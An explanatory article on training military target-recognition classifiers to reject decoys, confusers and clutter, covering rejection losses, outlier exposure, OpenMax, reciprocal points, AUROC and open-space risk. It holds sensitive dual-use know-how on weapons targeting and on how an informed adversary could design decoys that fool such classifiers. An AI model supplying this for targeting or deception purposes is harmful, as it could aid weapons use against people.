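# Training Target Classifiers to Reject Decoys, Confusers and Everything Else That Is Not a Target

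## Decoys, confusers and what a target classifier is asked to do

Automatic target recognition (ATR) is software that finds and names military objects in sensor data, such as tanks in a radar image or missile launchers in an infrared video. In the standard textbook *Automatic target recognition*, Schachter (2020) dates the work to the 1960s and says it is in demand because pilots and analysts receive more imagery than they can watch without tiring. A target is an object of a type on the software's list, such as the T-72, a Soviet-designed tank. Sensors mostly record other things, such as trees, sheds, lorries, bulldozers and, occasionally, imitation tanks that an opponent has put up to draw missiles.

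Developers can train a classifier on images of non-targets as well as targets, or add a rule that rejects anything that does not resemble a target closely enough. Both methods help, but it is much less clear how well they generalise. A model that rejects decoys may have learned general differences between decoys and real equipment, or it may only recognise the decoys in its training set, which an opponent can replace with different ones.

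### From an image to a report

Suppose an aircraft's radar has imaged several square kilometres of ground, including a bulldozer at the edge of a wood. Running an elaborate classifier over every patch of the image would take too long, so a fast first stage, called the detector or prescreener, scans it all and keeps only what stands out, such as a small cluster of bright pixels. In *An Overview of Automatic Target Recognition* (1993), Dudgeon and Lacoss described the whole system as a pipeline in which each step is more specific to the targets and uses more computation per item, but processes fewer items. The bulldozer passes the first stage because it is a compact steel object in front of trees. The software then crops a small rectangle around it, called an image chip, and sends the chip to the next stage.

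Radar systems often add another filter, a discrimination stage that removes false alarms from natural background before classification begins. *Fifty Years of SAR Automatic Target Recognition* (Zhou, Liu and colleagues, 2025) credits Lincoln Laboratory, an American research centre, with the classic three-stage design that includes this filter. A bulldozer would probably pass this stage too, since it is not part of the natural background.

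The classifier then scores the chip against each type on its list. The software compares the scores with a threshold and reports a location, a name and a probability estimate, which a person then reviews. "Humans still make the final decision", Schachter wrote of the systems of 2020, though his last chapter concerns weapons that would operate without that person. In such a weapon, the classifier would be the last check against firing a missile at a bulldozer mistaken for a target.

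How many candidates the classifier must reject depends on the detector that feeds it. *Definitions and Performance Measures*, the textbook's opening chapter, plots two detectors. To catch 95% of the targets, one must send the classifier 8 candidates per image and the other must send 64, which leaves the classifier far more to reject.

### Why every object gets a target's name

Suppose the list holds three names: tank, truck and armoured personnel carrier. A typical neural network produces a raw number z for each name and converts the three into probabilities with a formula called softmax:

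pᵢ = exp(zᵢ) / Σⱼ exp(zⱼ)

The results always add up to 1. If the bulldozer's chip yields raw numbers of 2.0, 0.5 and 0.1, the probabilities are 0.73, 0.16 and 0.11, and the classifier reports "tank, 73%". The classifier is working correctly, but the 73% is conditional on the object being one of the three named targets, and there is no output for anything else. Raw numbers of −8.0, −9.5 and −9.9 would give exactly the same percentages, because softmax depends only on the differences between them, so the percentages don't show when the response to all three names is weak. With N names, the top one always receives at least 1/N. A system that reports the largest output will therefore give a target's name to a bulldozer, a rock or a blank chip.

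This matters because detectors also pass on objects that are not listed targets, as *Successive Embedding and Classification Loss for Aerial Image Classification* (2017) points out before testing its networks on objects of unlisted types. One remedy is to add a reject class, an output that means "not a target", and train it on examples of non-targets. *Definitions and Performance Measures* allows a label of this kind, "other", at any level of detail, so a system might report "some other main battle tank".

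The other fix is a threshold. *The Comparability of Model Fusion to Measured Data in Confuser Rejection* (Flynn, Ebersole and Zelnio, 2025), work partly done at the US Air Force Research Laboratory, labels an object by the network's largest output only if the overall strength of the network's internal response to the image reaches a cut-off. Otherwise the object counts as unknown. The network is also trained, through its loss function, to respond weakly to non-targets. The fix was partial, since even with 25 networks averaged together, many non-targets cleared the cut-off and were labelled as one of two of the ten targets.

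*A demonstration of the confuser and likelihood modeling benefits for target detection* (Ross, Bryant and Zelnio, 2005) describes the choice more generally. It contrasts systems that model only targets, and declare a target whenever the match is close enough, with systems that also model look-alikes and compare the matches across all their models. A bulldozer may match a tank model fairly well, but it should match a bulldozer model better if the library includes one.

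### Decoy, confuser, clutter

A decoy is an object made to be mistaken for a target. A confuser, like the bulldozer, is a real object that happens to resemble a target to the sensor. Clutter is everything else in the scene that can set off a detection, such as rocks, buildings, trees or a hot patch of ground.

The literature uses these terms more loosely. *Target detection in synthetic aperture radar imagery* (2018) counts vehicles as clutter along with buildings and trees, while *Definitions and Performance Measures* reserves "confuser" for a target-like object that testers deliberately insert into an experiment. The confusers of Flynn and colleagues are vehicle types from the same radar collections as their targets, which the experimenters left off the target list. Still, researchers have long treated look-alikes and background as separate problems. In *Classification and rejection of MSTAR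 data*, Ramamoorthy and Casasent (2004) ran one set of rejection tests on confuser vehicles and another on clutter, using MSTAR, a public set of radar images of military vehicles. People may face the same difficulty as software. The Air Force Research Laboratory (1999) measured how people's detection of a missile launcher in simulated radar images changed when the scene included up to four M-548 tracked cargo carriers.

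Sorting objects by origin matters, even though a chip carries no record of who made the object or why, because only the decoy's maker reacts to the classifier. Bulldozer manufacturers will not alter the blade because an air force has learned to recognise it, and rocks do not change. Collecting more examples of confusers and clutter should therefore steadily improve a classifier's ability to reject them. A decoy maker, however, has a reason to build a different decoy when the current one stops working. Schachter lists the need to assume an adversary who is actively trying to defeat recognition among the peculiarities of the military problem, and *Definitions and Performance Measures* warns that the results of a test that ignores decoys and changes in enemy tactics may not carry over to operations.

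Cost limits the maker's freedom. According to an article in War on the Rocks, a decoy should cost less than the equipment it imitates and take less effort than the opponent spends on finding or destroying it. A classifier that makes decoys more expensive is therefore useful even if it never catches all of them.

Four awkward objects show where the distinction holds:

- A wooden missile launcher is a decoy, and about as clear a case as there is. Even so, the same object on the owner's own firing range is a training aid.
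- The bulldozer is a confuser. If an army parks a row of them where launchers would normally stand, it is using confusers as decoys, and the opponent must then reckon with someone who chooses which bulldozers to park and how.
- A burnt-out tank has the shape of a target and no military value. *Definitions and Performance Measures* includes the hulk of a vehicle among the cases that the people labelling the images must settle beforehand. If they decide that wrecks do not count, the wreck is a very difficult confuser. If a crew drags it to a new position to draw fire, it is doing a decoy's work.
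- A fishing boat used as a weapon is a target, whatever it looks like. The textbook's list of modern targets already includes "technicals", civilian vehicles fitted with weapons. Here training on non-targets can do harm: the more ordinary fishing boats a model has learned to reject, the more readily it may reject this one. Disguised boats of this sort are the decoy problem turned round.

An object's origin depends on how it is used as much as on how it was made, and in the last two cases an image of the object alone may not be enough to determine the label.

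### What each sensor records

An ordinary camera records reflected light, which shows an object's outline, colour, texture and shadow. Inflatable and plywood copies are most effective against this kind of sensor because they can reproduce the size, shape and paint of the original. This takes very little material. According to the Centre for Air Power Studies (2024), an Indian think tank, most inflatable tanks weigh under 100 kilograms, while a real T-72 weighs more than 40 tonnes.

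Thermal infrared cameras record heat that the object itself gives off, so they can help reveal that a decoy lacks a real vehicle's mass. Thick armour warms slowly in the morning and cools slowly at night, whereas the temperature of fabric or thin board follows the sun and the air much more closely. A running vehicle also has hot spots. Schachter mentions the engine, exhaust, wheels and driveshaft, which each look different depending on whether they are on or were recently in use. A tank without a hot engine is not necessarily a fake, because a real tank that has stood all night has no hot engine either, and as Dudgeon and Lacoss note, a tank can be hotter or colder than its background. A decoy could also imitate the slow response of armour. Sanders reports a surrogate vehicle part whose surface temperature stayed close to that of thick metal plate through a full day and night.

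In synthetic aperture radar (SAR), an aircraft sends out radio pulses as it flies and collects the echoes from many positions along its path. A computer combines them into an image far sharper than the antenna could produce from any single position. In the simulated set-up of *Learning Robust Representations for Automatic Target Recognition* (2018), the aircraft circles the object and the software builds each image from one segment of the orbit. SAR supplies its own illumination, so it works by day and night, and it is less sensitive to weather. *Discriminative models for robust image classification* (2016) lists these as its main attractions. But the images are hard to read, because a vehicle appears as a pattern of bright points where metal edges and corners return the pulse, overlaid with a grainy noise called speckle, and the pattern changes as the vehicle turns.

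Bare fabric and plywood return a much weaker echo than steel, so a copy that looks convincing in a photograph may hardly register on radar. Decoy makers have long known this. The patent *Radiation detectable inflatable decoy* mentions metal-coated inflatables as an existing device against radar-guided weapons. A US Army report that Leland and Hanshaw compiled around 1981 has separate chapters for full-scale decoys and for devices that imitate a target only in the thermal or radar band and need not look like it at all. Mönch's *Inflatable Decoys Featuring Thermal, IR and Radar Signatures* describes an inflatable Abrams tank and Black Hawk helicopter at a trade fair, advertised as having all three signatures, but does not establish how good those signatures are. A coated balloon may return a strong echo without the right pattern of echoes, which a classifier needs to identify a target.

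### Two kinds of error, and AUROC

A false acceptance calls a non-target a target. A false rejection calls a target a non-target. The threshold trades one against the other, as eight invented scores show:

| Object | Kind | Score | Threshold 0.50 | Threshold 0.80 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| T-72 in the open | target | 0.95 | correct | correct |
| Inflatable T-72 | decoy | 0.90 | false acceptance | false acceptance |
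| Missile launcher | target | 0.85 | correct | correct |
| T-72, turret turned | target | 0.75 | correct | false rejection |
| Bulldozer | confuser | 0.70 | false acceptance | correct |
| T-72 against trees | target | 0.60 | correct | false rejection |
| Lorry | confuser | 0.30 | correct | correct |
| Rock outcrop | clutter | 0.10 | correct | correct |

Raising the threshold from 0.50 to 0.80 rejects the bulldozer but also loses two tanks. Rejecting the inflatable too would take a threshold above 0.90, which would leave only one of the four targets.

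Researchers use the AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve, to compare classifiers without fixing a threshold. The curve plots the share of targets accepted against the share of non-targets accepted as the threshold moves. The area equals the probability that a randomly chosen target scores higher than a randomly chosen non-target, so 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. The table has four targets and four non-targets, which make 16 pairs of a target and a non-target. The target scores higher in 12 of them, so the AUROC is 0.75.

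Without the inflatable in the test, the same classifier's AUROC is 11 out of 12, or 0.92. Against the inflatable alone, it is 0.25, worse than chance. An AUROC therefore depends on both the model and the choice of non-targets. Flynn and colleagues report 0.82 for a single network trained only on simulated radar images and 0.95 for 25 networks trained with 250 real images added. They treat the confuser as the positive class, which doesn't change what the AUROC means. Both values are specific to the vehicles they held out.

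A classifier with a good AUROC can also produce many false reports, because targets are scarce. If 1,000 chips contain 10 targets, a classifier that accepts 90% of targets and 5% of everything else reports 9 targets and about 50 other objects. Very low error rates are also hard to confirm. *Definitions and Performance Measures* calculates that to verify a rate of 0.001 false alarms per square kilometre, testers would have to establish what is on the ground across an area nearly the size of Connecticut.

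### The fourth decoy

Suppose developers train a classifier on real tanks and on decoys A, B and C, and it rejects new images of all three decoys. Can we conclude anything about whether it will reject decoy D, which it wasn't trained on?

In the first version of the question, D comes from another workshop, whose owner has never heard of the classifier. Developers can test this case by holding some types back from training. A trained confuser is a non-target type that developers show to the model in training, and a held-out confuser is one that they save for the test. The Air Force laboratory's terms are "in-library" and "out-of-library". Flynn and colleagues used ten vehicle types as targets, three as trained confusers and the rest only for testing. Developers can split decoys in the same way. If the model rejects D, then D probably shares whatever gave away A, B and C. That might be the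 absence of something every real tank must have. It might equally be a shortcut cue, a feature that happens to separate the classes in the data but has no necessary link to what the object is, such as the lawn on which one team photographed all four decoys.

In the second version, D's designer knows that the classifier recognises A, B and C. The classifier accepts a share s(D) of D's images as a target. A held-out test estimates the average of s over designs that people chose without regard to the classifier. The informed designer wants the design with the largest s that the budget allows, and that value can be far above the average. A model might reject 95% of held-out decoys and still accept one cheap design nearly every time.

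Whether the designer finds that design depends partly on information, since experimenting on the classifier reveals much more than knowing only that three decoys failed. It also depends on what the model has learned to use. D needs only a better seam if the model relies on a visible seam in the fabric, but it will be expensive if the model relies on something that takes forty tonnes of steel to produce.

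## How a classifier is trained to reject

Training determines whether a network relies on a seam in the fabric or on something that only heavy armour can produce. Developers choose which images to show the network and which outputs to count as wrong, and the methods for teaching rejection differ in both choices.

These methods all share most of their machinery. The network turns an image chip x into a list of numbers called features, written F(x). A final layer converts the features into logits, the raw numbers that go into softmax. A loss function measures the error. The usual one, cross-entropy, is −log p, where p is the probability the network gave to the correct name and log is the natural logarithm. It is 0 when p is 1 and grows without limit as p approaches 0. After each batch of images, the training software shifts the network's weights slightly in the direction that lowers the loss.

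### One more output

A network with K target classes and a reject class has K + 1 outputs. Developers train all of them by cross-entropy on a mixture of targets and labelled non-targets. The bulldozer from before had logits of 2.0, 0.5 and 0.1 for tank, truck and armoured personnel carrier. If the fourth logit, for reject, starts at 0, the reject output has a probability of 9% and the loss is 2.41. Training raises the fourth logit and lowers the others, the tank's most of all. Raising only the fourth logit to 3.0 would increase the reject probability to 66% and reduce the loss to 0.41.

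When a network with a reject output is given an object of a type missing from its training set, such as an unfamiliar crane, it either rejects the object or labels it as a target. Developers can add a rule that rejects any object whose highest class probability falls below a threshold, but this rejects more real tanks as well as more cranes.

Dhamija, Günther and Boult (2018), in *Reducing Network Agnostophobia*, trace the idea to 1990 work by Matan and colleagues, who added a constant, exp(α), to the softmax denominator. This is equivalent to adding an output with a fixed logit α. With α = 0, the weak logits of −8.0, −9.5 and −9.9 give the tank a probability of about 0.03%, compared with 73% under ordinary softmax. A reject class goes further by having the network compute the extra logit for each image.

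Detectors for everyday photographs have long included a reject class, called the "background class", and it works well on the usual test sets. Dhamija and colleagues suspect that these results overstate how well it works, because the way the test sets are built almost guarantees that their non-targets resemble those in training. They also object that training with a single reject output pushes the features of all non-targets toward one region, even though a bulldozer, a rock and an inflatable decoy have little in common.

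### Training for an undecided answer

Their alternative does without the extra output. The network keeps only its C target names, and the developers train it to spread its probability evenly over all of them whenever the image shows a confuser. Targets get the ordinary cross-entropy. For a confuser, the entropic open-set loss is

J_E(x) = −(1/C) Σ log σ_c(x)

where σ_c(x) is the softmax probability of name c and the sum runs over all C names.

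Suppose a bulldozer produces a logit of 4 for the tank and 1 for each of the other two targets. Softmax turns these into probabilities of 0.91, 0.045 and 0.045. Their negative logs are 0.09, 3.09 and 3.09, and the loss is the average of those, 2.09. The loss is lowest, at log 3 or 1.10, when the three logits are equal and each probability is one third. A training step therefore lowers the tank's logit and raises the other two. The network still outputs only target names for a new object, so rejection depends on a threshold on the largest probability. With three targets, that threshold has to be above one third.

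There is a gap in this loss. The logits (10, 10, 10) give 1.10 just as (0, 0, 0) do, so a network can respond strongly to a bulldozer and still achieve the minimum, as long as its responses cancel out. A slightly different bulldozer may upset the balance. Dhamija and colleagues closed the gap with a second term based on the length of the feature vector, ‖F(x)‖, which is the square root of the sum of its squared entries. They had noticed that ordinary networks already tend to produce shorter feature vectors for unfamiliar images, and the new term exaggerates the tendency. The Objectosphere loss adds to J_E, with a weight λ,

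- max(ξ − ‖F(x)‖, 0)² if x is a target,
- ‖F(x)‖² if x is a confuser.

The number ξ (the Greek letter xi) is the minimum length set for a target's feature vector. With ξ = 50, a target whose vector has length 30 has a penalty of (50 − 30)² = 400 before weighting, and a confuser of the same length has a penalty of 30² = 900. Training lengthens the target's vector until it reaches 50, where the penalty stops, and shortens the confuser's towards zero. If the final layer adds no constants, the total loss for a confuser has only one minimum, at a feature vector of zeros, where all the logits are zero too.

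The length also provides a new score to threshold. Dhamija and colleagues multiply it by the largest softmax probability. Flynn and colleagues, who set ξ to 50 for their radar networks, use the length alone and choose the threshold that maximizes the share of confusers rejected minus the share of targets lost. That rule treats losing 1% of the targets as equal to accepting 1% of the confusers, but an operator might well weigh these errors differently.

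Dhamija and colleagues measured feature lengths in a small network that classifies handwritten digits. With ordinary training, the average length was 95 for digits and 32 for unfamiliar images. The entropic loss alone changed these to 50 and 1.5, and the Objectosphere loss, which adds the second term, changed them to 77 and 2.2. Most of the separation in this network therefore came from the entropic loss. The second term helped more in a chemical application with 20 amino acids as the known classes, where *Raman spectroscopy in open world learning settings using the Objectosphere approach* (2021) reports 89% fewer inconclusive results than with the entropic loss.

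Like the reject class, both losses need non-targets that are labelled or at least identifiable. The Objectosphere loss also needs values for λ and ξ. Dhamija and colleagues suggest choosing them by training on half of the non-target types and testing on the other half, which requires extra training runs and uses up types that could have been kept for the final test.

### The reject class against the new losses

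*Reducing Network Agnostophobia* is also one of the few works to directly compare these methods with a reject class. One set of experiments trained the digit network with handwritten Latin letters as non-targets and tested it on material that included characters from the Indian script Devanagari. The other set used a larger network and CIFAR-10, a collection of small colour photographs in ten classes such as ships and dogs. Its non-targets came from the related collection CIFAR-100, with half of the broad object groups used for training and the other half for testing. The test material also included photographs of house numbers.

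The table gives the share of known images that each network classified correctly with the threshold set to accept a fixed share of unknown images. Each network rejected or misclassified the rest of the known images.

| Method | Digits; Devanagari, 1% let through | Photographs; house numbers, 1% | Photographs; unseen CIFAR-100 groups, 10% | Same, 1% | Same, 0.1% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Softmax threshold, no non-targets in training | 8% | 46% | 51% | 23% | 7% |
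| Reject class | 75% | 48% | 60% | 34% | 16% |
| Entropic open-set loss | 96% | 43% | 59% | 35% | 18% |
| Objectosphere loss | 97% | 51% | 63% | 36% | 19% |
| Objectosphere, probability times length | no gain | 55% | 66% | 43% | 26% |

The new losses win easily on the digits, but on the photographs the reject class holds up much better than the paper's argument would suggest. It is level with the entropic loss on the unseen CIFAR-100 groups and five points ahead of it on house numbers, and only the method in the last row of the table beats it by much. The digit network had just two features per image so that the experimenters could plot them. A reject class may suffer more than usual with so few features, so the photographs seem the better guide to a working system.

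Every method misses many targets when it is set to reject most confusers. If the unseen CIFAR-100 groups were confusers and the ten known classes were targets, a classifier with a reject class would name 60% of the targets correctly while letting through one confuser in ten. Tightening the threshold to let through one in a hundred would lower this to 34%, and one in a thousand to 16%. These networks date from 2018, and a better one would start from a higher accuracy.

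The choice of non-targets also made a large difference. Training the digit network with CIFAR photographs as non-targets did not make it robust to handwritten letters, but training it with letters did make it robust to CIFAR photographs. Letters are hard negatives for a digit network because they resemble digits. A photograph of a frog differs from a digit in so many ways that the network can reject it without learning anything about the shape of digits.

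### Outlier exposure

Nobody can photograph every object that a sensor might meet, but large general image collections are cheap. Hendrycks, Mazeika and Dietterich (2018), in *Deep Anomaly Detection with Outlier Exposure*, proposed using them wholesale. They took a finished classifier and trained it a little further to minimise

average over known images of −log σ_y(x) + λ × average over outliers of H(U; σ(x))

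where y is the correct name, U is the uniform distribution and H is the cross-entropy between U and the network's output. Written out, H is −(1/C) Σ log σ_c(x), the same formula as the entropic open-set loss. What distinguishes outlier exposure is the data. The outliers for most of the small-image experiments came from 80 Million Tiny Images, a collection scraped from the web, after the experimenters had removed images that also appear in the CIFAR sets. They set λ to 0.5 for images, low enough to leave ordinary accuracy almost unchanged.

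If all goes well, the classifier assigns a new object to a target class with only a low probability, and a threshold rejects it. Hendrycks and colleagues measure the share of known images that the system wrongly rejects when it catches 95% of the outliers. Outlier exposure cut this share from 34.9% to 9.5% for a CIFAR-10 classifier, from 63.5% to 28.2% for Places365 (a set of photographs of scenes), and from 62.7% to 38.5% for CIFAR-100, whose hundred classes lie closer together. In a target classifier, these wrongly rejected images would be missed targets. The averages include some very easy outliers, such as random noise. When the outliers were all photographs of textures, the CIFAR-10 classifier still wrongly rejected 12.2% of its known images after outlier exposure.

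Variety in the outlier set mattered more than its size. Hendrycks and colleagues trained a CIFAR-10 classifier with outliers from CIFAR-100 and scored it by the area under the precision–recall curve, a measure related to the AUROC that accounts for how rare the outliers are. The score was 78.5% with 10 outlier classes, 85.1% with 30 and 85.3% with 50. The outlier classes and the known classes all came from one collection of everyday photographs, so the result does not show that 30 kinds of confuser are enough for a military classifier.

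When the experimenters used artificial outliers, made by distorting images with noise, the network memorised the statistical pattern of the noise and detected new outliers no better than before. A team that trains on decoys from a single workshop runs the same risk, because the network could memorise that workshop's paint or fabric. Hendrycks and colleagues saw a similar problem with text, where the network could use easy cues to tell the two data sets apart until the researchers processed the outliers to resemble the known material more closely.

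The two 2018 papers differ somewhat on how close the outliers must be to the targets. Dhamija and colleagues found photographs useless for teaching a digit classifier to reject letters. Hendrycks and colleagues trained a house-number classifier with web images as outliers, and its wrongful rejections fell from 6.4% to 0.1% when the test outliers were letters from street scenes. The results may differ because house numbers are themselves colour photographs, and perhaps also because the web images were so varied, with some possibly containing lettering. Hendrycks and colleagues also found that giving extra weight to difficult outliers improved detection of the hardest cases but slightly weakened detection of plain noise. A developer would probably accept that trade-off, since decoys are designed to be hard cases.

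Hendrycks and colleagues also tried a reject class with the same outliers, and found it less competitive than training the network to spread its output evenly across the known classes. *BackMix* (2025) describes methods that use auxiliary outliers as highly sensitive to the choice of outliers, because the network learns whatever biases they carry. Suitable outliers are also hard to find for military sensors, because image collections from the web contain very few radar chips. Sisti and Bennette (2022) studied ways to obtain them for overhead imagery and synthetic aperture radar in *Open-set recognition for automatic target recognition*.

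### Rejecting without examples of non-targets

The remaining methods learn from targets alone. Each computes a score for the image and compares it with a cut-off, τ. In the general form given by *Open Horizons* (2025), the classifier reports the class with the largest logit if the unfamiliarity score s(x) is at most τ, and "unknown" otherwise. Developers can set τ without any decoy images by choosing a value that rejects, say, the 5% of held-out target images with the highest scores. This fixes the share of targets the classifier misses, as long as targets in the field look like the held-out images, but it doesn't control the share of decoys the classifier accepts.

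**Softmax and logit thresholds.** The simplest score is the largest softmax probability. It needs no change to the network, but softmax discards the overall strength of the response, as the bulldozer example showed. Dhamija and colleagues' digit network gave most unfamiliar characters a high probability for some digit, so a threshold strict enough to reject them also rejected most of the digits, hence the 8% in the table. Recalibrating the probabilities is not an obvious fix because, as *MetaMax* (2022) points out, conventional calibration methods assume that every input belongs to a known class.

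The largest logit keeps that information. A cut-off of 5 would accept a tank whose largest logit is 9.0 and reject the bulldozer, whose largest logit is only 2.0, even if softmax gave both 73%. But it would also reject real tanks half hidden by trees if their largest logit were only 4.

**OpenMax.** Bendale and Boult (2015), in *Towards Open Set Deep Networks*, compare the whole pattern of logits with the pattern typical of each class. A picture of a hammerhead shark should also produce fairly high logits for other sharks and for whales, and very low ones for baseballs. If an image gets a high hammerhead logit without the rest of that pattern, something is wrong. The method runs on a finished network, as follows:

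1. For each class, average the logit vectors of the training images that the network classified correctly.
2. Measure how far each of those images lies from its class average, and fit a Weibull curve, a standard statistical model for extreme values, to the largest distances. Bendale and Boult used the 20 largest.
3. For a new image, measure its distance from the averages of its top-scoring classes and read off from the curves how extreme each distance is.
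4. Reduce each of those logits accordingly, and add the amounts removed to a new output, "unknown".
5. Apply softmax to all the outputs, including the new one. Reject the image if "unknown" comes first or if the winning probability is below a threshold.

Suppose an object has logits of 6 for "tank" and 2 and 1 for two other classes, which softmax turns into a 98% probability for "tank". For simplicity, suppose the method adjusts only the tank logit. If the object is so far from the average tank that the method removes 80% of that logit, 1.2 remains and 4.8 goes to "unknown", which then has the highest probability, at 90%. If the object is close to the average and the method removes only 10% of the logit, the probability for "tank" is still about 95%.

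Bendale and Boult tested this on 80,000 images: 50,000 from the thousand classes their network was trained on, 15,000 from other classes, and 15,000 computer-generated "fooling" images, designed to get high scores while looking like nothing in particular. OpenMax handled 3,450 more images correctly than the best softmax threshold. Fitting the curves to more than 20 distances rejected more unknown images but also more images from the known classes, and the overall score eventually fell.

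Bendale and Boult warn that OpenMax will probably not reject an unknown class that is only a fine variant of a known one, because its logits will nearly match the known class's pattern. It accepts an unfamiliar kind of shark as a familiar one, for example, and would probably accept a good decoy tank as a real tank for the same reason.

**Reciprocal points.** Many methods represent each class by a typical example and measure how near a new image comes to it. *Learning Open Set Network with Discriminative Reciprocal Points* (2020) turned this round by learning, for each class k, a point Pᵏ in feature space that stands for everything that is not k. Chen, Peng and colleagues (2021), in *Adversarial Reciprocal Points Learning for Open Set Recognition*, developed the idea further. The probability of a class grows with the image's distance d from that class's "non-class" point:

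p(k | x) = exp(γ d(x, Pᵏ)) / Σᵢ exp(γ d(x, Pⁱ))

where γ sets how sharply distance turns into probability. Cross-entropy on this formula drives tanks away from the "non-tank" point. Left alone, it would drive them away without limit, so a second term, max(d − R, 0), penalises any training image that lies further than a learned margin R from its own class's point (this term uses plain Euclidean distance, whereas the first also takes account of direction). The known classes end up around the edge of a bounded region, and unfamiliar objects, which excite the network less, should fall in the middle.

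A new object's score is its distance from the farthest point. A tank might lie at distances 9, 3 and 2 from the "non-tank", "non-truck" and "non-carrier" points and so score 9, while an unfamiliar crane at 3, 3 and 2 scores only 3. A cut-off between 3 and 9 rejects the crane, but it also rejects any tank whose image is so poor that it lies closer to the middle of the points and scores below the cut-off.

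Training needs no real non-targets, but Chen and colleagues offer an optional stage in which a second network generates confusing images to train the classifier on. They added it because a simple generator could otherwise produce images that confused the classifier, even images quite unlike any known class. The cut-off separated ordinary unfamiliar objects from known classes well enough, but it worked less well on images optimised to confuse the classifier.

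### Is a good classifier enough?

These methods may work partly because they make the network better at telling the known classes apart. *Open-Set Recognition* (Vaze, Han and colleagues, 2021) compared networks by how accurately they named known classes and how well they rejected unknown ones. Networks that were better at the first also tended to be better at the second, with a correlation of 0.95 across the standard small benchmarks. On ImageNet, a much larger collection of photographs, the correlation across different kinds of network was 0.88 when the unknown classes resembled the known ones and 0.63 when they did not.

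Vaze and colleagues then improved a plain classifier with ordinary changes such as longer training, more varied distortions of the training images and softer labels. On a benchmark with 20 known classes and 180 unknown ones, these changes raised the AUROC of a softmax threshold from the 57.7% reported in earlier papers to 82.7%. Using the largest logit instead raised it to 83.0%. Reciprocal points with generated images reached 82.5% with the same improved training. Averaged over six benchmarks, the two methods differed by 0.03 percentage points. Better training of a standard network could therefore have produced much of the progress that earlier papers credited to special rejection methods.

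A claimed gain from a new rejection method means little unless the older method was trained equally well. Vaze and colleagues compared only methods that use no extra data, which excluded outlier exposure and reject classes trained on real confusers, so their results do not show that non-target examples are unnecessary.

The plain classifier also did worse when unknown objects resembled the known ones. Vaze and colleagues tested this on types of aircraft, a task closer to target recognition than classifying frogs and ships. They trained on 50 types and sorted the unseen types by how many visible attributes they shared with the known ones. Scoring by the largest logit gave an AUROC of 90.7% on the easy unseen types and 82.3% on the harder ones. On ImageNet, making the unknown classes more similar to the known ones lowered performance by five to six points, roughly ten times the drop from adding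 thousands more unknown classes. Testing on many unrelated objects is therefore a weak check on a classifier that will face a few good copies of its targets.

Comparisons from 2025 and 2026 do not show one method to be clearly best. *Nearest-Class Mean and Logits Agreement for Wildlife Open-Set Recognition* (2025) tested several methods on photographs of African and Swedish animals. The best AUROC was 94.2% on the African set and 97.8% on the Swedish set, but PostMax's results differed by 13.6 points between the two sets, while those of the paper's own method differed by 1.7. *Beyond the Simplex* (2026) separates the effect of training from that of the scoring rule more carefully. It trains each network without outliers, then freezes it and applies eleven scoring rules to the same features. Three of its five benchmarks still use CIFAR photographs, including one with four known classes and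 ten unknown ones that Vaze and colleagues had specifically criticised. They argued that a network trained to recognise only aeroplanes, cars, ships and lorries may reject a bee or a porcupine because of some low-level difference between the pictures, without having learned anything about what makes something a lorry.

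## What theory says about one class for everything else

Every test set contains finitely many objects, but a reject class also has to cover all the non-targets outside the test set. Theorists have therefore asked what guarantees are possible for non-targets that the developers never thought of.

"Not a target" is easy to define as a class, since an object either is a T-72 or it isn't. *Is Out-of-Distribution Detection Learnable?* (Fang, Li and colleagues, 2022) puts everything unfamiliar into one extra class before proving any results. But such a class is hard to learn from examples. *Toward Open Set Recognition* (Scheirer, Rocha and colleagues, 2013) repeats an adaptation of Tolstoy's line about happy and unhappy families, in which positive examples are all alike but each negative example differs in its own way.

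### Open-space risk

Scheirer and colleagues began with the support vector machine, a classifier that puts a flat boundary between two classes, as far as possible from the examples on both sides. In their illustration, it learns to separate dogs from birds and frogs. It classifies everything on the dog side of the boundary as a dog, however far from the boundary it is, including a raccoon unlike anything in the training set.

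Their name for this danger is open-space risk. Let f(x) be 1 where the classifier accepts x as a target and 0 elsewhere. Let S be a large ball around all the training targets, and let O be the part of the ball that is far from them. Then

R_O(f) = ∫_O f(x) dx / ∫_S f(x) dx

Open-space risk is the share of the accepted region that lies far from any target the classifier has seen. The review *Towards Robust Pattern Recognition* (2020) gives a later, more precise definition, in which open space is everything outside the balls of radius r around the training samples. Training minimises the open-space risk plus a weighted measure of the errors on the training data. Without the error term, a classifier could lower its risk by accepting almost nothing.

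For example, a classifier might use only the strength of an object's radar echo relative to an average tank's, on an invented scale. The training tanks fill the range from −1 to 1, and the known decoys, which have an overly reflective coating, lie near 3. The classifier accepts everything below 1.5 and makes no mistakes on the training data. But it also accepts a new decoy with a very weak echo at −3, which is as unlike a tank as the known decoys are, though in the opposite direction.

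Suppose S runs from −10 to 10, and "far" means more than 0.5 from the nearest training tank. The accepted region is 11.5 units long and 8.5 of them are open space, so the risk is 74%. If S ran from −100 to 100, the risk would be 97%. The risk is useful for comparing classifiers on the same S. It is not an error rate, because it measures how much open space the classifier accepts, not how often objects turn up there. Scheirer and colleagues present the formula as one of several possible definitions.

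Their remedy is a second boundary parallel to the first. Placing it at −1.5 reduces the accepted region to |x| < 1.5, which has no open-space risk. The classifier now rejects the decoy at −3, but it also rejects a real tank at −2, whose echo is weaker than any in training because trees partly hide it. Moving the second boundary to −2.5 would accept the tank but also any decoy between −2.5 and −1.5. The training data don't show where the boundary belongs, since they contain nothing on that side. Images of tanks among trees would help, so a varied set of targets matters as well as a varied set of decoys.

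Two parallel boundaries can't enclose a region once there is more than one measurement. If the sensor measures length as well as echo, the classifier still accepts anything with the right echo, including a shed forty metres long. Enclosing a region with flat boundaries takes at least one more boundary than there are measurements, so a network with 512 features needs at least 513. If each kind of decoy in training supplied one boundary, the developers would need more than 500 kinds, chosen so that their boundaries surrounded the targets.

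Later models avoid this by making the probability of "target" fall with distance from the training data in every direction, which needs no decoys. *One-vs-Rest Network-based Deep Probability Model for Open Set Recognition* (2020) argues that only a few shallow models behave this way. For deep networks, it redefines open space by how strongly the network's units respond. The bounded region is therefore in the network's internal features, and two very different images can have nearly the same features.

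### Is rejection far from the examples an accident?

The one-measurement case suggests a general argument against the reject class:

1. Non-targets have no common feature.
2. Training constrains the boundary only near the examples.
3. Any correct rejection elsewhere is therefore accidental.

The first premise is true of non-targets as a whole, but a classifier can reject them all without finding a common feature if it has learned a property that every target has. For example, if every tank contains tonnes of steel that warm up slowly, the network can reject whatever warms up quickly. The argument therefore depends on a different premise, that training does not favor this property over a cue that merely marks the decoys in the training set. That premise is often correct, because the loss can be equally low with either cue if both separate the training images perfectly.

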